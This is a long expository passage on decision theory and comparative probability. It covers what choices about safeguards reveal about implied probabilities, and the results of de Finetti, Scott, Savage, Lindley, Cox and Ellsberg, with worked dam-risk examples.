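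This result sets only an upper limit, so the company might think the chance is 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 3 billion. The limit also covers only the period when the safeguard works. If $20 million buys ten years of protection, the refusal implies a chance below 0.04% over the decade, or roughly 1 in 25,000 a year.

More choices would narrow the range. A company that would pay $20 million for the safeguard but not $30 million puts the chance between 0.04% and 0.06%. This is a rough version of Ramsey's procedure, but few boards have to decide whether to buy the same safeguard at several prices.

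### What funding one project first implies

A company with several projects to choose from can rank them by how much expected loss each avoids per dollar, which is rpL/C. If it funds project A before project B on this basis, then

p(A)/p(B) ≥ (r(B) × L(B)/C(B)) / (r(A) × L(A)/C(A)).

Suppose projects A and B each cost $1 million. Project A halves the chance of a $10 million loss from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick staff into handing over passwords or money), and project B cuts the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by a tenth. Project A avoids an expected loss of p(phishing) × $5 million, and project B avoids p(catastrophe) × $1 billion. Funding project A first therefore implies that the phishing loss is at least 200 times as likely as the catastrophe.

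Again, this is only an inequality. It fits a 100% chance of phishing and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, but it fits 1% and 0.005% equally well. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the chance of catastrophe can't be above 0.5%. If the company also funds the second project, that chance must be at least 0.1% by the threshold rule. The two decisions together limit it to a fivefold range, about as narrow as a band on the National Risk Register, though nobody at the company has mentioned a probability.

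The dam committee's ranking is less surprising under this rule than under a ranking by expected loss, which implied that a collapse was less than one-fiftieth as probable as a chemical leak. Suppose strengthening the dam costs £50 million and removes almost all the danger, while new valves at the port cost £1 million and halve the chance of a leak. Each pound spent on the dam avoids £40 × p(dam) of expected loss, and each pound spent on the valves avoids £20 × p(leak). Choosing the valves first implies only that a collapse is no more than half as probable as a leak, and few members would object to that. An outsider who assumed the wrong basis for the ranking would get the upper limit on the dam's relative probability wrong by a factor of 25.

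### Why a choice may not reveal even a limit

All these calculations assume that the outsider knows every quantity except the probability, but in practice he rarely does. The decision about the $20 million safeguard depends on the product p × r × L, so the company may have refused because it thinks the loss is unlikely, doubts that the safeguard works, or doesn't much care about the loss. Economists call this an identification problem. Different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choice, so an observer cannot tell from the choice alone which combination led to it.

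If the company's engineers think the safeguard would remove only 5% of the danger, refusing it implies a chance below 0.4%, ten times the original limit. If the company has $5 billion in assets and counts only its own losses, bankruptcy limits its loss to $5 billion instead of $100 billion. Refusing a safeguard that would halve the danger then implies only that the chance is below 0.8%.

Values differ widely even among professionals looking at the same case. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, about a patient with a possible clot in the lung. Each was asked how much they would regret leaving a sick patient untreated, compared with giving a healthy one a harmful treatment. The ratio of the two regrets ranged from 0.75 to 49.5. At those extremes, a doctor would treat once the probability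 of a clot exceeded 57% or 2% respectively, so the same prescription from two of these doctors could imply very different beliefs.

Later work on thresholds tries to make such values explicit. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values and preferences. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* starts from two earlier thresholds, one for the probability of disease and one for how highly the patient values her current health. When both are plotted on a chart, a decision to treat corresponds to a whole region of beliefs and values.

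**Risk aversion.** Someone minimising expected loss treats a $10 billion loss as a thousand times as bad as a $10 million one, but many people don't. Suppose a homeowner has $400,000, including a $300,000 house, and pays $1,500 a year to insure the house against total destruction. If she were minimising expected loss, she would buy the policy only if the yearly chance of destruction was at least 0.5%. But if every halving of her wealth hurts her equally, as it does when her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, the policy is worth buying at any chance above about 0.27%. An outsider who ignored her risk aversion would conclude that she put the chance at 0.5% or more, which is nearly twice the true minimum. Boslough (2019) reports a similar view that spending more than the probability-weighted benefit can be justified for threats to the whole planet. Some people also pay to avoid unknown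 odds, as in Daniel Ellsberg's examples.

A bet can misrepresent a person's probabilities if the event would change how much she values money. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance next year might pay only $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if war comes, because money would be worth about a tenth as much to her afterwards. An outsider who overlooked this would infer that she thinks the chance is 1%. Ramsey guarded against such distortions by first measuring values with "ethically neutral" claims, such as how the coin lands, which nobody cares about for their own sake. Elliott has since proved a version of the theory that doesn't need them. But ordinary bets and budget decisions about a catastrophe don't include a separate step to measure values, and a catastrophe changes the value of almost everything else.

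**Fixed budgets.** A department with $5 million can't buy a $20 million safeguard, however likely its members think the loss is. A budget large enough to buy the safeguard can still distort the inference. If the company can spend all its money on projects that avoid $3 of expected loss per dollar, it will refuse any safeguard that avoids less. Its refusal then implies only that the chance of the $100 billion loss is below 0.12%. When projects can't be partly funded, the choices also may not match a ranking by expected loss avoided per pound. With £10 million, a committee does best to fund two £5 million projects that each avoid £8 million of expected loss, and to reject a £6 million project that avoids £12 million, even though it avoids more per pound. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) similarly cautions that choosing which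 of several catastrophes to avert "is not straightforward".

**Legal duties and habit.** If a regulator requires training against phishing, the company will fund it first, however worried it is about the catastrophe. Habit can have the same effect when a board renews last year's budget. Djulbegovic and colleagues found signs of habit among the doctors they studied. They told the doctors that the patient had a 50% chance of a clot and gave them a threshold above which treatment was justified. Even so, a model that only weighed expected benefits against harms fitted the doctors' choices less well than one that also included regret and the automatic responses that come from long training.

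That comparison overstated how far the doctors departed from the calculating model. In one version of the case, the treatment's benefits and harms were equal, so the threshold was 50%, the same as the probability the doctors had been given. Expected-utility reasoning is indifferent at that point, but the researchers counted all 25 refusals as departures from it. The sample was also small. Even so, the survey shows the difficulty, because one doctor refused treatment in the version where the threshold was 25%. An outsider applying the rule would conclude that this doctor put the chance of a clot below 25%, though the researchers had said it was 50%. *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds and Its Application* (1992) likewise concludes that factors other than the probability of disease may affect doctors' diagnostic decisions.

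### What a person believes and what would justify the choice

The threshold rule is more useful for testing whether a choice is justified than for inferring what someone believes. A company might privately put the chance of its $100 billion loss at 1% and refuse the safeguard out of habit, so the refusal doesn't show that the company believes the chance is below 0.04%. But the refusal makes sense on expected-loss grounds only if the chance is that low, and one can ask the board whether it accepts that. If the board says the chance is higher, it has to change its decision or give another reason for it.

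Friedman's argument that supporting an action implies believing it has some minimum chance of success therefore applies only to people who weigh benefits against drawbacks. People who act from duty or routine may have no such belief, though a critic can still work out how likely success would have to be for their choice to be worthwhile.

The American judge Richard Posner applied the method to disasters in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). The science writer Ronald Bailey reports in *Reason* that Posner calculated an "implied probability" of an asteroid strike from public spending on asteroid defence and a loss of $3 quadrillion if a strike killed 1.5 billion people. Posner could compare the result with the astronomers' estimate, which Bailey gives as 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million a year. A gap between the two figures would show that the spending didn't match the estimate, given the value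 Posner put on the loss. It wouldn't show that officials disbelieved the astronomers, since they could accept the estimate and still spend the wrong amount.

The inferred probability depends heavily on the values assigned to the losses. Posner reached $3 quadrillion by valuing each life at $2 million, whereas the US government has put an American life at $9.1 million or more (Insurance Journal, 2017). Suppose a government spends $30 million a year on asteroid defence and this removes the whole danger. At $2 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a strike is at least 1 in 100 million. At $9.1 million, a chance of 1 in 455 million is enough. If the spending removes only a tenth of the danger, both minimum chances rise tenfold. According to *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004), Posner acknowledges that putting a price on extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary.

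The calculation is just as sensitive when it starts from the probability. Insurance Journal multiplies the $3 quadrillion by a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000 and gets an expected cost of $12 billion a year. Bailey's figures for the same number of deaths give $30 million to $60 million. The two estimates are presumably for asteroids of different sizes. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One* that objects one or two kilometres across strike every 100,000 to 1 million years, and ten-kilometre ones every 50 to 100 million years.

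Parson also points out that asteroids are the only one of Posner's four main risks whose probabilities scientists can estimate objectively. For bioterrorism, Bailey guesses that American spending implies a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills 100 million Americans. He adds that Posner gives no estimate of his own, which makes it hard to argue that the spending is too low. Posner thinks the method can help even when the probabilities are little better than speculation. Parson agrees with Posner that all four risks deserve more effort, but finds that the case for this rests mostly on separate arguments about each risk rather than on the shared method.

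Deliberate attacks pose a further difficulty because the probability may depend on the company's choice. Healy objects to Posner's use of simple cost-benefit sums for decisions about preventive war, because opponents also plan and respond. Similarly, phishing criminals who see a company strengthen one defence may attack another.

### When the best option may not be worth taking

In August 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan, sent the US Secretary of Defense a review of the war. The International Security Assistance Force's *Commander's Initial Assessment* (2009) warns that "continued under-resourcing will likely cause failure". It says that "success is achievable", but that extra forces alone would not ensure it. It promises to define the minimum forces needed for "an acceptable level of risk", without saying what that level is. McChrystal later recommended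 40,000 more troops. According to Friedman and colleagues, he told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success in this important mission".

That advice ranks the options by their chance of success. To decide whether the best option was worth its cost, Obama also needed to know how much it would raise that chance. If p₁ is the chance of success with the extra troops, p₀ the chance without them, V the value of success and C the expected cost of sending them, the deployment is worthwhile on these terms when

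(p₁ − p₀) × V > C.

McChrystal's words fit a rise in the chance of success from 5% to 15%, but also one from 10% to 80%. If the cost of the deployment was a fifth of the value of success, the troops had to raise the chance by more than 20 percentage points to be worth sending. The deployment would then have been worthwhile only in the second case, though it was the best option for winning the war in both.

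Friedman and colleagues say that General McChrystal's report did not explicitly address whether the improvement would justify the cost. They connect this with US military doctrine, which requires planners to find the actions that maximise the chances of success but not necessarily to state those chances. McChrystal also took the mission as given. His review was meant to assess whether the force could achieve it, how, and with what resources. If his recommendation only answered those questions, it committed him to a comparison between the options but not to any minimum for p₁ − p₀. Anyone who approved the troops because the likely gains outweighed the costs was committed to a minimum of C/V.

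## When a consistent ranking must fit a probability

McChrystal's advice compared chances of success without putting a number on any of them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti began studying such comparisons in the 1930s. He started with the relation "at least as likely as" and asked which rules a person's comparisons must obey before numbers could replace them. The numbers would come from an agreeing probability, which is a probability function that ranks events in the same order as the person does.

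### De Finetti's rules and the case they miss

De Finetti's rules apply to a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and to every event built from them, such as "a or c". The philosopher Jason Konek lists five of these rules in *Comparative Probabilities*.

1. A certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
2. Every event is at least as likely as an impossible one.
3. If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
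4. Of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other.
5. Adding the same new outcomes to two events doesn't change their order.

Under the fifth rule, if a flood is more likely than a fire and only one disaster can happen, "flood or earthquake" must be more likely than "fire or earthquake". Every ordering that comes from probabilities obeys all five rules. De Finetti conjectured the converse, that every ordering that obeys all five rules has an agreeing probability.

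Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with an example that *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) and many other works still cite. It has five outcomes, a to e, and someone who judges that

- d is less likely than "a or c";
- "b or c" is less likely than "a or d";
- "a or e" is less likely than "c or d";
- "a, c or d" is less likely than "b or e".

If these judgements came from probabilities, the first would mean d < a + c, and the other three would give similar inequalities. The left-hand sides add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, and so do the right-hand sides, so the four inequalities together would imply that this sum is less than itself.

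Someone can hold these four views without breaking any of the five rules. One ranking that shows this starts by giving a to e the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 and ordering all 32 events by total weight. Among events with no outcome in common, there are exactly four ties: 6 = 1 + 5, 2 + 5 = 1 + 6, 1 + 10 = 5 + 6, and 1 + 5 + 6 = 2 + 10. These are the four comparisons in the list. Breaking each tie in the direction the list requires, and doing the same when both sides gain the same extra outcome, completes the ranking. The fifth rule holds because shared outcomes never affect the result. The third holds because no three events have the same weight, so the tie-breaks can't form a circle. The finished ranking obeys every rule, but no set of weights can produce it.

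### Scott's repair

The logician Dana Scott published the simplest repair in 1964. Suppose each event in the example has a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens. If a, c or d happens, two of the four left-hand tickets and two of the four right-hand tickets pay. If b or e happens, one ticket on each side pays. The two sets of tickets pay the same total in every case, so it makes no sense to think that each right-hand ticket is more likely to pay than its partner.

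Scott turned this into a rule about two equally long lists of events that contain the same number of true events whatever happens. If each event in the first list is at least as likely as its partner in the second, then each must be exactly as likely as its partner. This rule replaces de Finetti's third and fifth rules, which are special cases of it. The third, for example, follows from comparing the list X, Y, Z with the list Y, Z, X. When the number of outcomes is finite, a ranking has an agreeing probability if and only if it obeys Scott's rule and rules 1, 2 and 4.

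The proof treats comparisons as gambles. If someone thinks X is at least as likely as Y, she should accept a gamble that pays £1 if X happens and costs £1 if Y happens. Her comparisons generate one collection of acceptable gambles and another of unacceptable ones. Scott's rule guarantees that the collections don't overlap, so a flat surface can separate them because of their shape. The angle of that surface gives the probabilities.

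Scott's rule is harder to check than it looks because it covers lists of every length. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains that no finite set of axioms can replace it for comparative probability in general. A person could therefore check her ranking for every familiar kind of mistake and find none, even though no probability fits it.

Most risk rankings are too short to run into this problem. The emergency committee compared six dangers but never asked whether "dam collapse or river flood" was more likely than "chemical leak or refinery explosion", so it broke rule 4 by having no opinion. Konek proves a version of Scott's theorem that drops rule 4. If an incomplete ranking obeys the other rules, at least one probability function agrees with every comparison it makes. For a list of six dangers ordered from most to least likely, any six decreasing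 numbers between 0 and 1 will work. The claim that consistent rankings fit a probability is therefore true of the committee's list, but an outsider learns almost nothing about the dam from this.

### How little a finite ranking fixes

A complete ranking can leave nearly as much open. Suppose an inspector finds water seeping from the foot of the dam and is sure that it has exactly one of three causes: recent rain, a broken drain or erosion inside the dam. She thinks rain is more likely than the drain, the drain is more likely than erosion, and rain is less likely than the other two together. Those judgements rank all eight events that can be formed from the three causes.

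The probability of rain must be below 1/2, since rain is less likely than not. It must also be above 1/3, because rain is the most likely of three causes whose probabilities add up to 1. The other two probabilities add up to more than 1/2, and the drain's is the larger, so it is above 1/4. It is also below 1/2, because the drain is less likely than rain. The probability of erosion, the least likely cause, must be below 1/3 but can be arbitrarily close to zero.

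| Cause | Range of agreeing probabilities |
|---|---|
| Rain | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Broken drain | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Erosion | 0 to 1/3 |

The inspector has made every comparison a ranking can contain, and the probability that the dam is eroding from within could still be 30% or one in a million. Her last judgement, that rain is less likely than the other two causes together, narrowed the ranges for rain and the drain but not for erosion. Without it, rain could have been anywhere from 1/3 to 1 and the drain anywhere from 0 to 1/2. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get the probability of a catastrophe from a ranking, since the catastrophe is usually ranked least likely.

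### Adding a lottery

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which only one probability function agrees with a ranking. These conditions require the ranking to cover many more events. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) reaches the same result from different axioms and shows how the ranking yields a number. For any whole number n, the person must be able to divide all the possibilities into n events that she considers equally likely, so each has probability 1/n. We can measure her credence in a collapse by counting how many of these events she can combine before they become as likely as the collapse. If she divides the possibilities into 10,000 events and thinks a collapse is more likely than one of them but less likely than two combined, her credence is between 1 and 2 in 10,000. Finer divisions narrow this range, and in the limit only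 one number remains.

All the possibilities must divide finely, not just some of them. Wakker's *Misunderstandings about Savage (1954)* gives an example that amounts to a faulty spinner. Two-thirds of the time it stops at one exact point on the dial, and otherwise it is equally likely to stop anywhere. If the two-thirds rises to three-quarters, any two stretches of the dial keep the same order, because a stretch that contains the special point is always more likely than one that doesn't. The ranking therefore fits more than one probability function, even though it covers infinitely many stretches.

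A list of six dangers is not nearly this rich, but adding a reference lottery can make it so. A reference lottery has known odds, such as a draw from a drum of numbered tickets, and somebody compares it with the event in question. Suppose a committee member will say only that the yearly chance of a collapse is between one in a million and one in ten. Four more comparisons might go as follows.

| Is a collapse likelier than drawing the one winning ticket from this many? | Answer | Range that remains |
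|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | No | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 3,200 |
| 56,000 | Yes | 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 3,200 |
| 13,000 | Yes | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 3,200 |
| 6,500 | Yes | 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 3,200 |

Each question splits the remaining range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The top of the range starts at 100,000 times the bottom. That ratio falls to about 316 after one answer, 18 after two, 4.2 after three, and 2 after four. The member has said only "yes" and "no". Unlike the spending decisions in the previous section, her answers don't depend on what the dam is worth or whether repairs would work.

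This is the best support so far for the claim that one can recover probabilities from purely comparative judgements, but it works only if the member can answer the questions. She may have no view on whether a collapse is more likely than a 1-in-13,000 draw, just as Konek has none on whether a particular rise in the price of copper is more likely than one in the price of nickel. If she can answer only the first question, the top of her range is still more than 300 times the bottom, and some theorists think it would be wrong to press her for a narrower range.

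It is also unclear whether her answers reveal a credence or create one. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* allows for both views. A realist can treat the counting procedure as measuring a degree of belief that the person already had. On the other view, she has a subjective probability only if the axioms are satisfied. This second view weakens the claim that a rating contains a hidden number, because a member who has never compared the dam with anything as finely graded as a lottery may have no such number. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* objects to infinite sets of events for a related reason, that nobody had yet shown that such measurement is possible in practice. It follows Ramsey in starting from a chance event with probability one-half but needs only a finite set of outcomes.

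### The Dutch book

So far nothing has shown that a person's judgements ought to fit some probability. The best-known argument that they should uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that she considers fair individually but that together guarantee her a loss.

Suppose the inspector gives numbers for the seepage: 50% for rain, 40% for the drain and 30% for erosion. Her ranking is the same as before, and probabilities such as 42%, 33% and 25% agree with it. But her own numbers add up to 120%. If she treats her credences as fair prices for tickets that pay £100, she will pay £50 for a ticket on rain, £40 for the drain and £30 for erosion.

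| True cause | She pays | She receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | £120 | £100 | −£20 |
| Broken drain | £120 | £100 | −£20 |
| Erosion | £120 | £100 | −£20 |

If her numbers had added up to only 80%, the bookmaker would have bought the three tickets from her for £80, and she would have had to pay out £100. Only credences that obey the rules of probability are safe from every such set of bets.

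The argument assumes that the inspector will buy or sell a bet at the same price, that bets she finds fair separately are fair together, and that each pound is worth the same to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and philosophers have disputed ever since what he meant to show and whether a sound version exists. A common objection is that losing money is a practical misfortune that doesn't obviously prove anything was wrong with her beliefs, and that she can avoid it by not gambling.

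The assumption about prices is most doubtful when evidence is thin. Konek describes an urn of ten balls, between three and seven of them black. Someone might pay no more than £3 for a ticket that pays £10 if a black ball is drawn, and refuse to sell the same ticket for less than £7. Nobody can guarantee her a loss by trading this ticket with her, because she won't trade at any price in between, yet she has no single probability for black. The philosopher Alexander Pruss goes further, describing a way to price bets that lets a person keep certain inconsistent credences and still escape every Dutch book. If he is right, the argument restricts how people bet more than what they believe.

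### A version for comparisons

The Dutch book argument requires betting prices, which someone who only ranks events hasn't given. In *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, Icard (2016) offers a related argument that starts from comparisons alone.

Suppose someone who holds the four judgements in the five-outcome example owns tickets on the four left-hand events, each of which pays £100 if its event happens. She thinks "a or c" likelier than d, so she should be willing to give up her ticket on d and a penny for a ticket on "a or c". The same goes for the other three pairs. After four exchanges, her new tickets will together pay exactly what the old ones would have paid in every case, so following her own ranking has left her four pence worse off for certain.

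Icard proves that people are systematically exposed to outcomes of this kind if and only if their comparisons can't agree with any probability function or set of probability functions. Because the result includes sets, the argument allows incomplete rankings. A committee member who can't compare the dam with a lottery isn't exposed merely because she has no opinion.

The argument still depends on a link between belief and choice. The person must prefer a prize on the more likely event, and she must judge each exchange separately. If she considered all four together, she would see that they cancel out and refuse the last one. A defender can reply that this only shows she can notice the problem in her judgements, since refusing the last exchange means going against one of those judgements.

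### Lindley's scores

The British statistician Dennis Lindley tried to make the argument without relying on betting. In 1982 he asked what would happen if people could express uncertainty with any numbers they liked and were then penalized according to how far those numbers were from the truth.

The usual penalty is the square of the error. If rain caused the seepage, the inspector's 50%, 40% and 30% are off by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the penalties add up to 0.50. They add up to 0.70 if the cause is the drain and 0.90 if it is erosion. The three forecasts total 20 points more than 100%. Taking a third of that excess off each leaves about 43%, 33% and 23%, and lowers the total penalties to 0.487, 0.687 and 0.887. The revised forecast is better whichever cause is true, so nobody who cares about accuracy has a reason to prefer the original.

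Squared error is a strictly proper score, which means that a person always expects to do best by stating their actual probability. Critics object that requiring a strictly proper score builds the conclusion into the argument. Lindley didn't require one, and Molinari (2023) sets out Lindley's theorem with four assumptions in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*.

- The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate statements, each of which depends only on the number given and on whether the statement is true.
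- A set of numbers is inadmissible if another set never does worse and sometimes does better.
- There is one admissible number for statements that are certainly false and a higher one for statements that are certainly true.
- The numbers can take any value in an interval, and penalties change smoothly with them.

Lindley concluded that admissible numbers need not be probabilities, but that a fixed formula must turn them into probabilities. If f(x, 1) is the penalty for giving the number x to a true statement and f(x, 0) the penalty for giving it to a false one, and f′ is the rate at which the penalty changes as x increases, the probability is

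P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1)).

The formula picks out the probability at which stating x would give the lowest expected penalty. Under squared error it returns x unchanged. Suppose instead that the penalty is the cube of the error's size. Then

P(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²),

and a stated 0.25 becomes a probability of 0.10. A forecaster who believed there was a 10% chance and wanted to minimise her expected penalty would say 25. A "risk score of 25 out of 100" could therefore be a perfectly sensible report of a one-in-ten chance, as long as readers knew which penalty she had in mind.

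Amirhossein Ajalloeian, who has improved on Lindley's argument, concludes that such representations must be "implicitly probabilistic", a phrase that would also fit Jones's claim. But the theorem doesn't apply to the ratings Jones was writing about, because "low", "medium" and "high" can't take every value in an interval. Nor does anyone penalise a risk committee by a known rule when a "medium" danger happens, so there is no f and therefore no formula to apply. Lindley shows what a person's numbers must be like if she gives numbers and is scored in a certain way, which doesn't establish that someone who gives only words has unstated numbers.

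Philosophers also disagree about what the transformation means, and Molinari reports two interpretations from Michael Titelbaum. A person's original numbers and the transformed ones describe the same state of mind if only the order of her beliefs matters, but different states if the sizes matter as well. Anyone who multiplies credences by losses has to take the second view, since 25% of the dam's £2 billion is £500 million and 10% is £200 million.

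Other objections concern the scoring itself. Accuracy may not be all that matters in a belief, since people also want beliefs to follow the evidence, and the two aims can conflict. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers reworked Lindley's problem in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* and found that some measures used in fuzzy logic are also admissible when penalties are added together. Fuzzy logic lets statements be partly true, and its users often present it as an alternative to probability. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments in general provide some evidence that credences should be probabilities, "but not very much".

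### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability from common sense, without appealing to bets or penalties. He assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers that meet two conditions. First, how strongly a person believes that something is false depends only on how strongly she believes that it is true. Second, her belief in "A and B" depends only on her belief in A and her belief in B supposing A. Cox concluded that the values in any such system can be relabelled to give ordinary probabilities. Many researchers in artificial intelligence considered this a decisive argument for using standard probability theory, and one called it the strongest there was.

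In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999) built a system with only twelve outcomes that meets Cox's two conditions but can't be relabelled in this way. He started with an ordinary probability function and altered it slightly, only for beliefs that suppose an event containing all of the last three outcomes.

The alteration affects how beliefs combine. Ordinary probabilities combine by multiplication, and it doesn't matter which pair is multiplied first. In Halpern's system it does matter for the degrees 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Combining the first two gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19. Combining the last two first gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives slightly less than 3/19. No relabelling can turn a rule like this into multiplication. The conflict doesn't produce a contradiction because the twelve outcomes contain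 no chain of events to which those three degrees apply in succession.

Cox's proof requires that the order in which numbers are combined make no difference, even for numbers that no actual belief takes. After a correction by Paul Snow, Halpern conceded in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that Cox had seen this and openly assumed it in 1946. Halpern still thought the assumption too strong to count as common sense. He accepts a rigorous proof by Jeff Paris, which instead requires degrees of belief to come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1. This is possible only with infinitely many events.

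One way to apply the theorem to a finite problem is to add irrelevant events, such as coin tosses, until the set of events is rich enough. This is the reference lottery again, and Halpern objects that it forces people to have beliefs about combinations of events that never interested them. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) proposes an assumption that it describes as more natural and that does not require an infinite domain. Halpern wrote that all the versions of the theorem he knew exclude a notion of belief with "only finitely many gradations". A risk scale with five likelihood categories is such a notion. Critics of numbers can also reject Cox's first step, which represents every belief as a real number and so makes any two beliefs comparable.

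### Contradictions and errors

None of these arguments proves that everyone has exact credences, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, says the claim that rational degrees of belief obey the probability rules is not especially controversial by the standards of philosophy. For people who do state numbers, those rules are a useful check. Suppose the emergency committee asks separate experts about the yearly chance of each kind of dam collapse. One says 1 in 2,000 for an earthquake, another says 1 in 3,000 for an extreme flood, and a third says 1 in 2,500 for internal erosion. The chair has put the chance of a collapse from any cause at 1 in 5,000. These estimates break the rules, because they make each single cause more probable than all causes together. If the minutes recorded all four chances only as "unlikely", the error would not show.

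If every collapse has one main cause, the experts' figures add up to a probability of about 1 in 810. The dam's expected loss is then about £2.5 million a year, six times that of a chemical leak with a 1-in-100 chance and a £40 million cost. With the chair's figure, both expected losses are £400,000. The contradiction therefore affects the ranking, and nobody would have noticed it if every entry had used the same word instead of a number.

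The rules of probability don't determine which figures the committee should change. The committee could raise the chair's estimate to 1 in 810, or keep it at 1 in 5,000 and cut the experts' figures to 1 in 20,000 for earthquakes, 1 in 20,000 for floods and 1 in 10,000 for erosion. Both sets of figures are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. A member who bets according to either set is therefore safe from Dutch books, but the figures in both may be far too low if the core of the dam has already cracked.

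Checking accuracy requires comparing forecasts with events. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) discusses a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, but it rains on only 20% of them. Her numbers may be coherent, and a listener who knows her record might do best to treat her 30% as 20%. The emergency committee has no such record for dam collapses.

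## Ranges and belief functions instead of a single probability

The rules of probability can expose a contradiction among the dam committee's figures only if the members have figures to give. In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described bets in which many reasonable people choose as if they had no such figures.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player first chooses between winning $100 if she draws a red ball and winning $100 if she draws a black one. Many people choose red. She then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many of those who chose red now choose "black or yellow".

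Let r, b and y be the player's probabilities for the three colours. If she always prefers the likelier prize, her choices imply that

r > b and b + y > r + y.

Subtracting y from both sides of the second inequality leaves b > r, which contradicts the first. The first choice makes sense only if she expects fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if she expects more than 30. She also breaks de Finetti's fifth rule, because the second pair of bets is just the first pair with yellow added to each bet.

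Yet the player has a reason for choosing this way. She knows that red wins one time in three and "black or yellow" two times in three, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of "red or yellow" anything from 1/3 to 1. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) concludes that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, "even approximately or qualitatively", though Ellsberg considered the behaviour deliberate and orderly. Even if the behaviour is a mistake, as a defender of single probabilities can argue, an outsider who saw only the first bet and inferred that the player expected fewer than 30 black balls would have misread her.

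### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set or range of probabilities instead of one. For the urn, the set contains one probability function for each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60. The lowest value these functions assign to an event is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. For black these are 0 and 2/3, and for red both are 1/3. The set contains more information than the separate ranges. Black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every function in the set assigns "black or yellow" exactly 2/3.

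The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley both developed theories of this kind. They hold that thin evidence can make an exact credence unreasonable, however clever the person who holds it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Most people would struggle to defend 54% over 18% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't help them. Elga disagrees with this view, but notes that Mark Kaplan, who supports it, calls the demand for exact credences "the sin of false precision".

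Someone with a range still has to make decisions. Suppose the dam committee puts the yearly chance of a collapse between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a monitoring system would halve that chance. The system would avoid between £20,000 and £1 million of expected loss a year. It is worth buying at every probability in the range if it costs £10,000 a year, and at none if it costs £2 million a year. If it costs £200,000 a year, it is worth buying only if the chance of a collapse is at least 1 in 5,000, and the range includes probabilities above and below that.

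Levi's basic rule permits any option that is best on at least one probability in the set, so the committee may buy the system or refuse it. (He adds conditions that depend on the chooser's values.) If the committee follows this rule and refuses, an outsider can infer only that the lowest probability in its range is no higher than 1 in 5,000, though the highest could be far above that.

A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Without the system, the expected loss could be as high as £2 million a year. With it, the cost and expected loss would total at most £1.2 million, so the rule favours buying it. The rule also reproduces the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. In the first choice, the lowest expected winnings are $33 for red and $0 for black. In the second, they are $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow".

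A third possibility is to act on the middle of the range, but the middle depends on the scale. The midpoint is about 1 in 2,000 on a linear scale, which favours buying, and about 1 in 7,000 on a logarithmic scale, which favours refusing.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks none of the available rules is acceptable. He imagines offering someone two bets, one right after the other, on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows in advance that she will be offered both, cares only about money, and won't change her opinion of H between the offers. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so Elga concludes that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

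Someone with an exact probability for H never refuses both bets, because Bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But suppose her probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Levi's basic rule then makes each bet optional, so she may refuse both and give up the $5 she was certain to gain by taking both.

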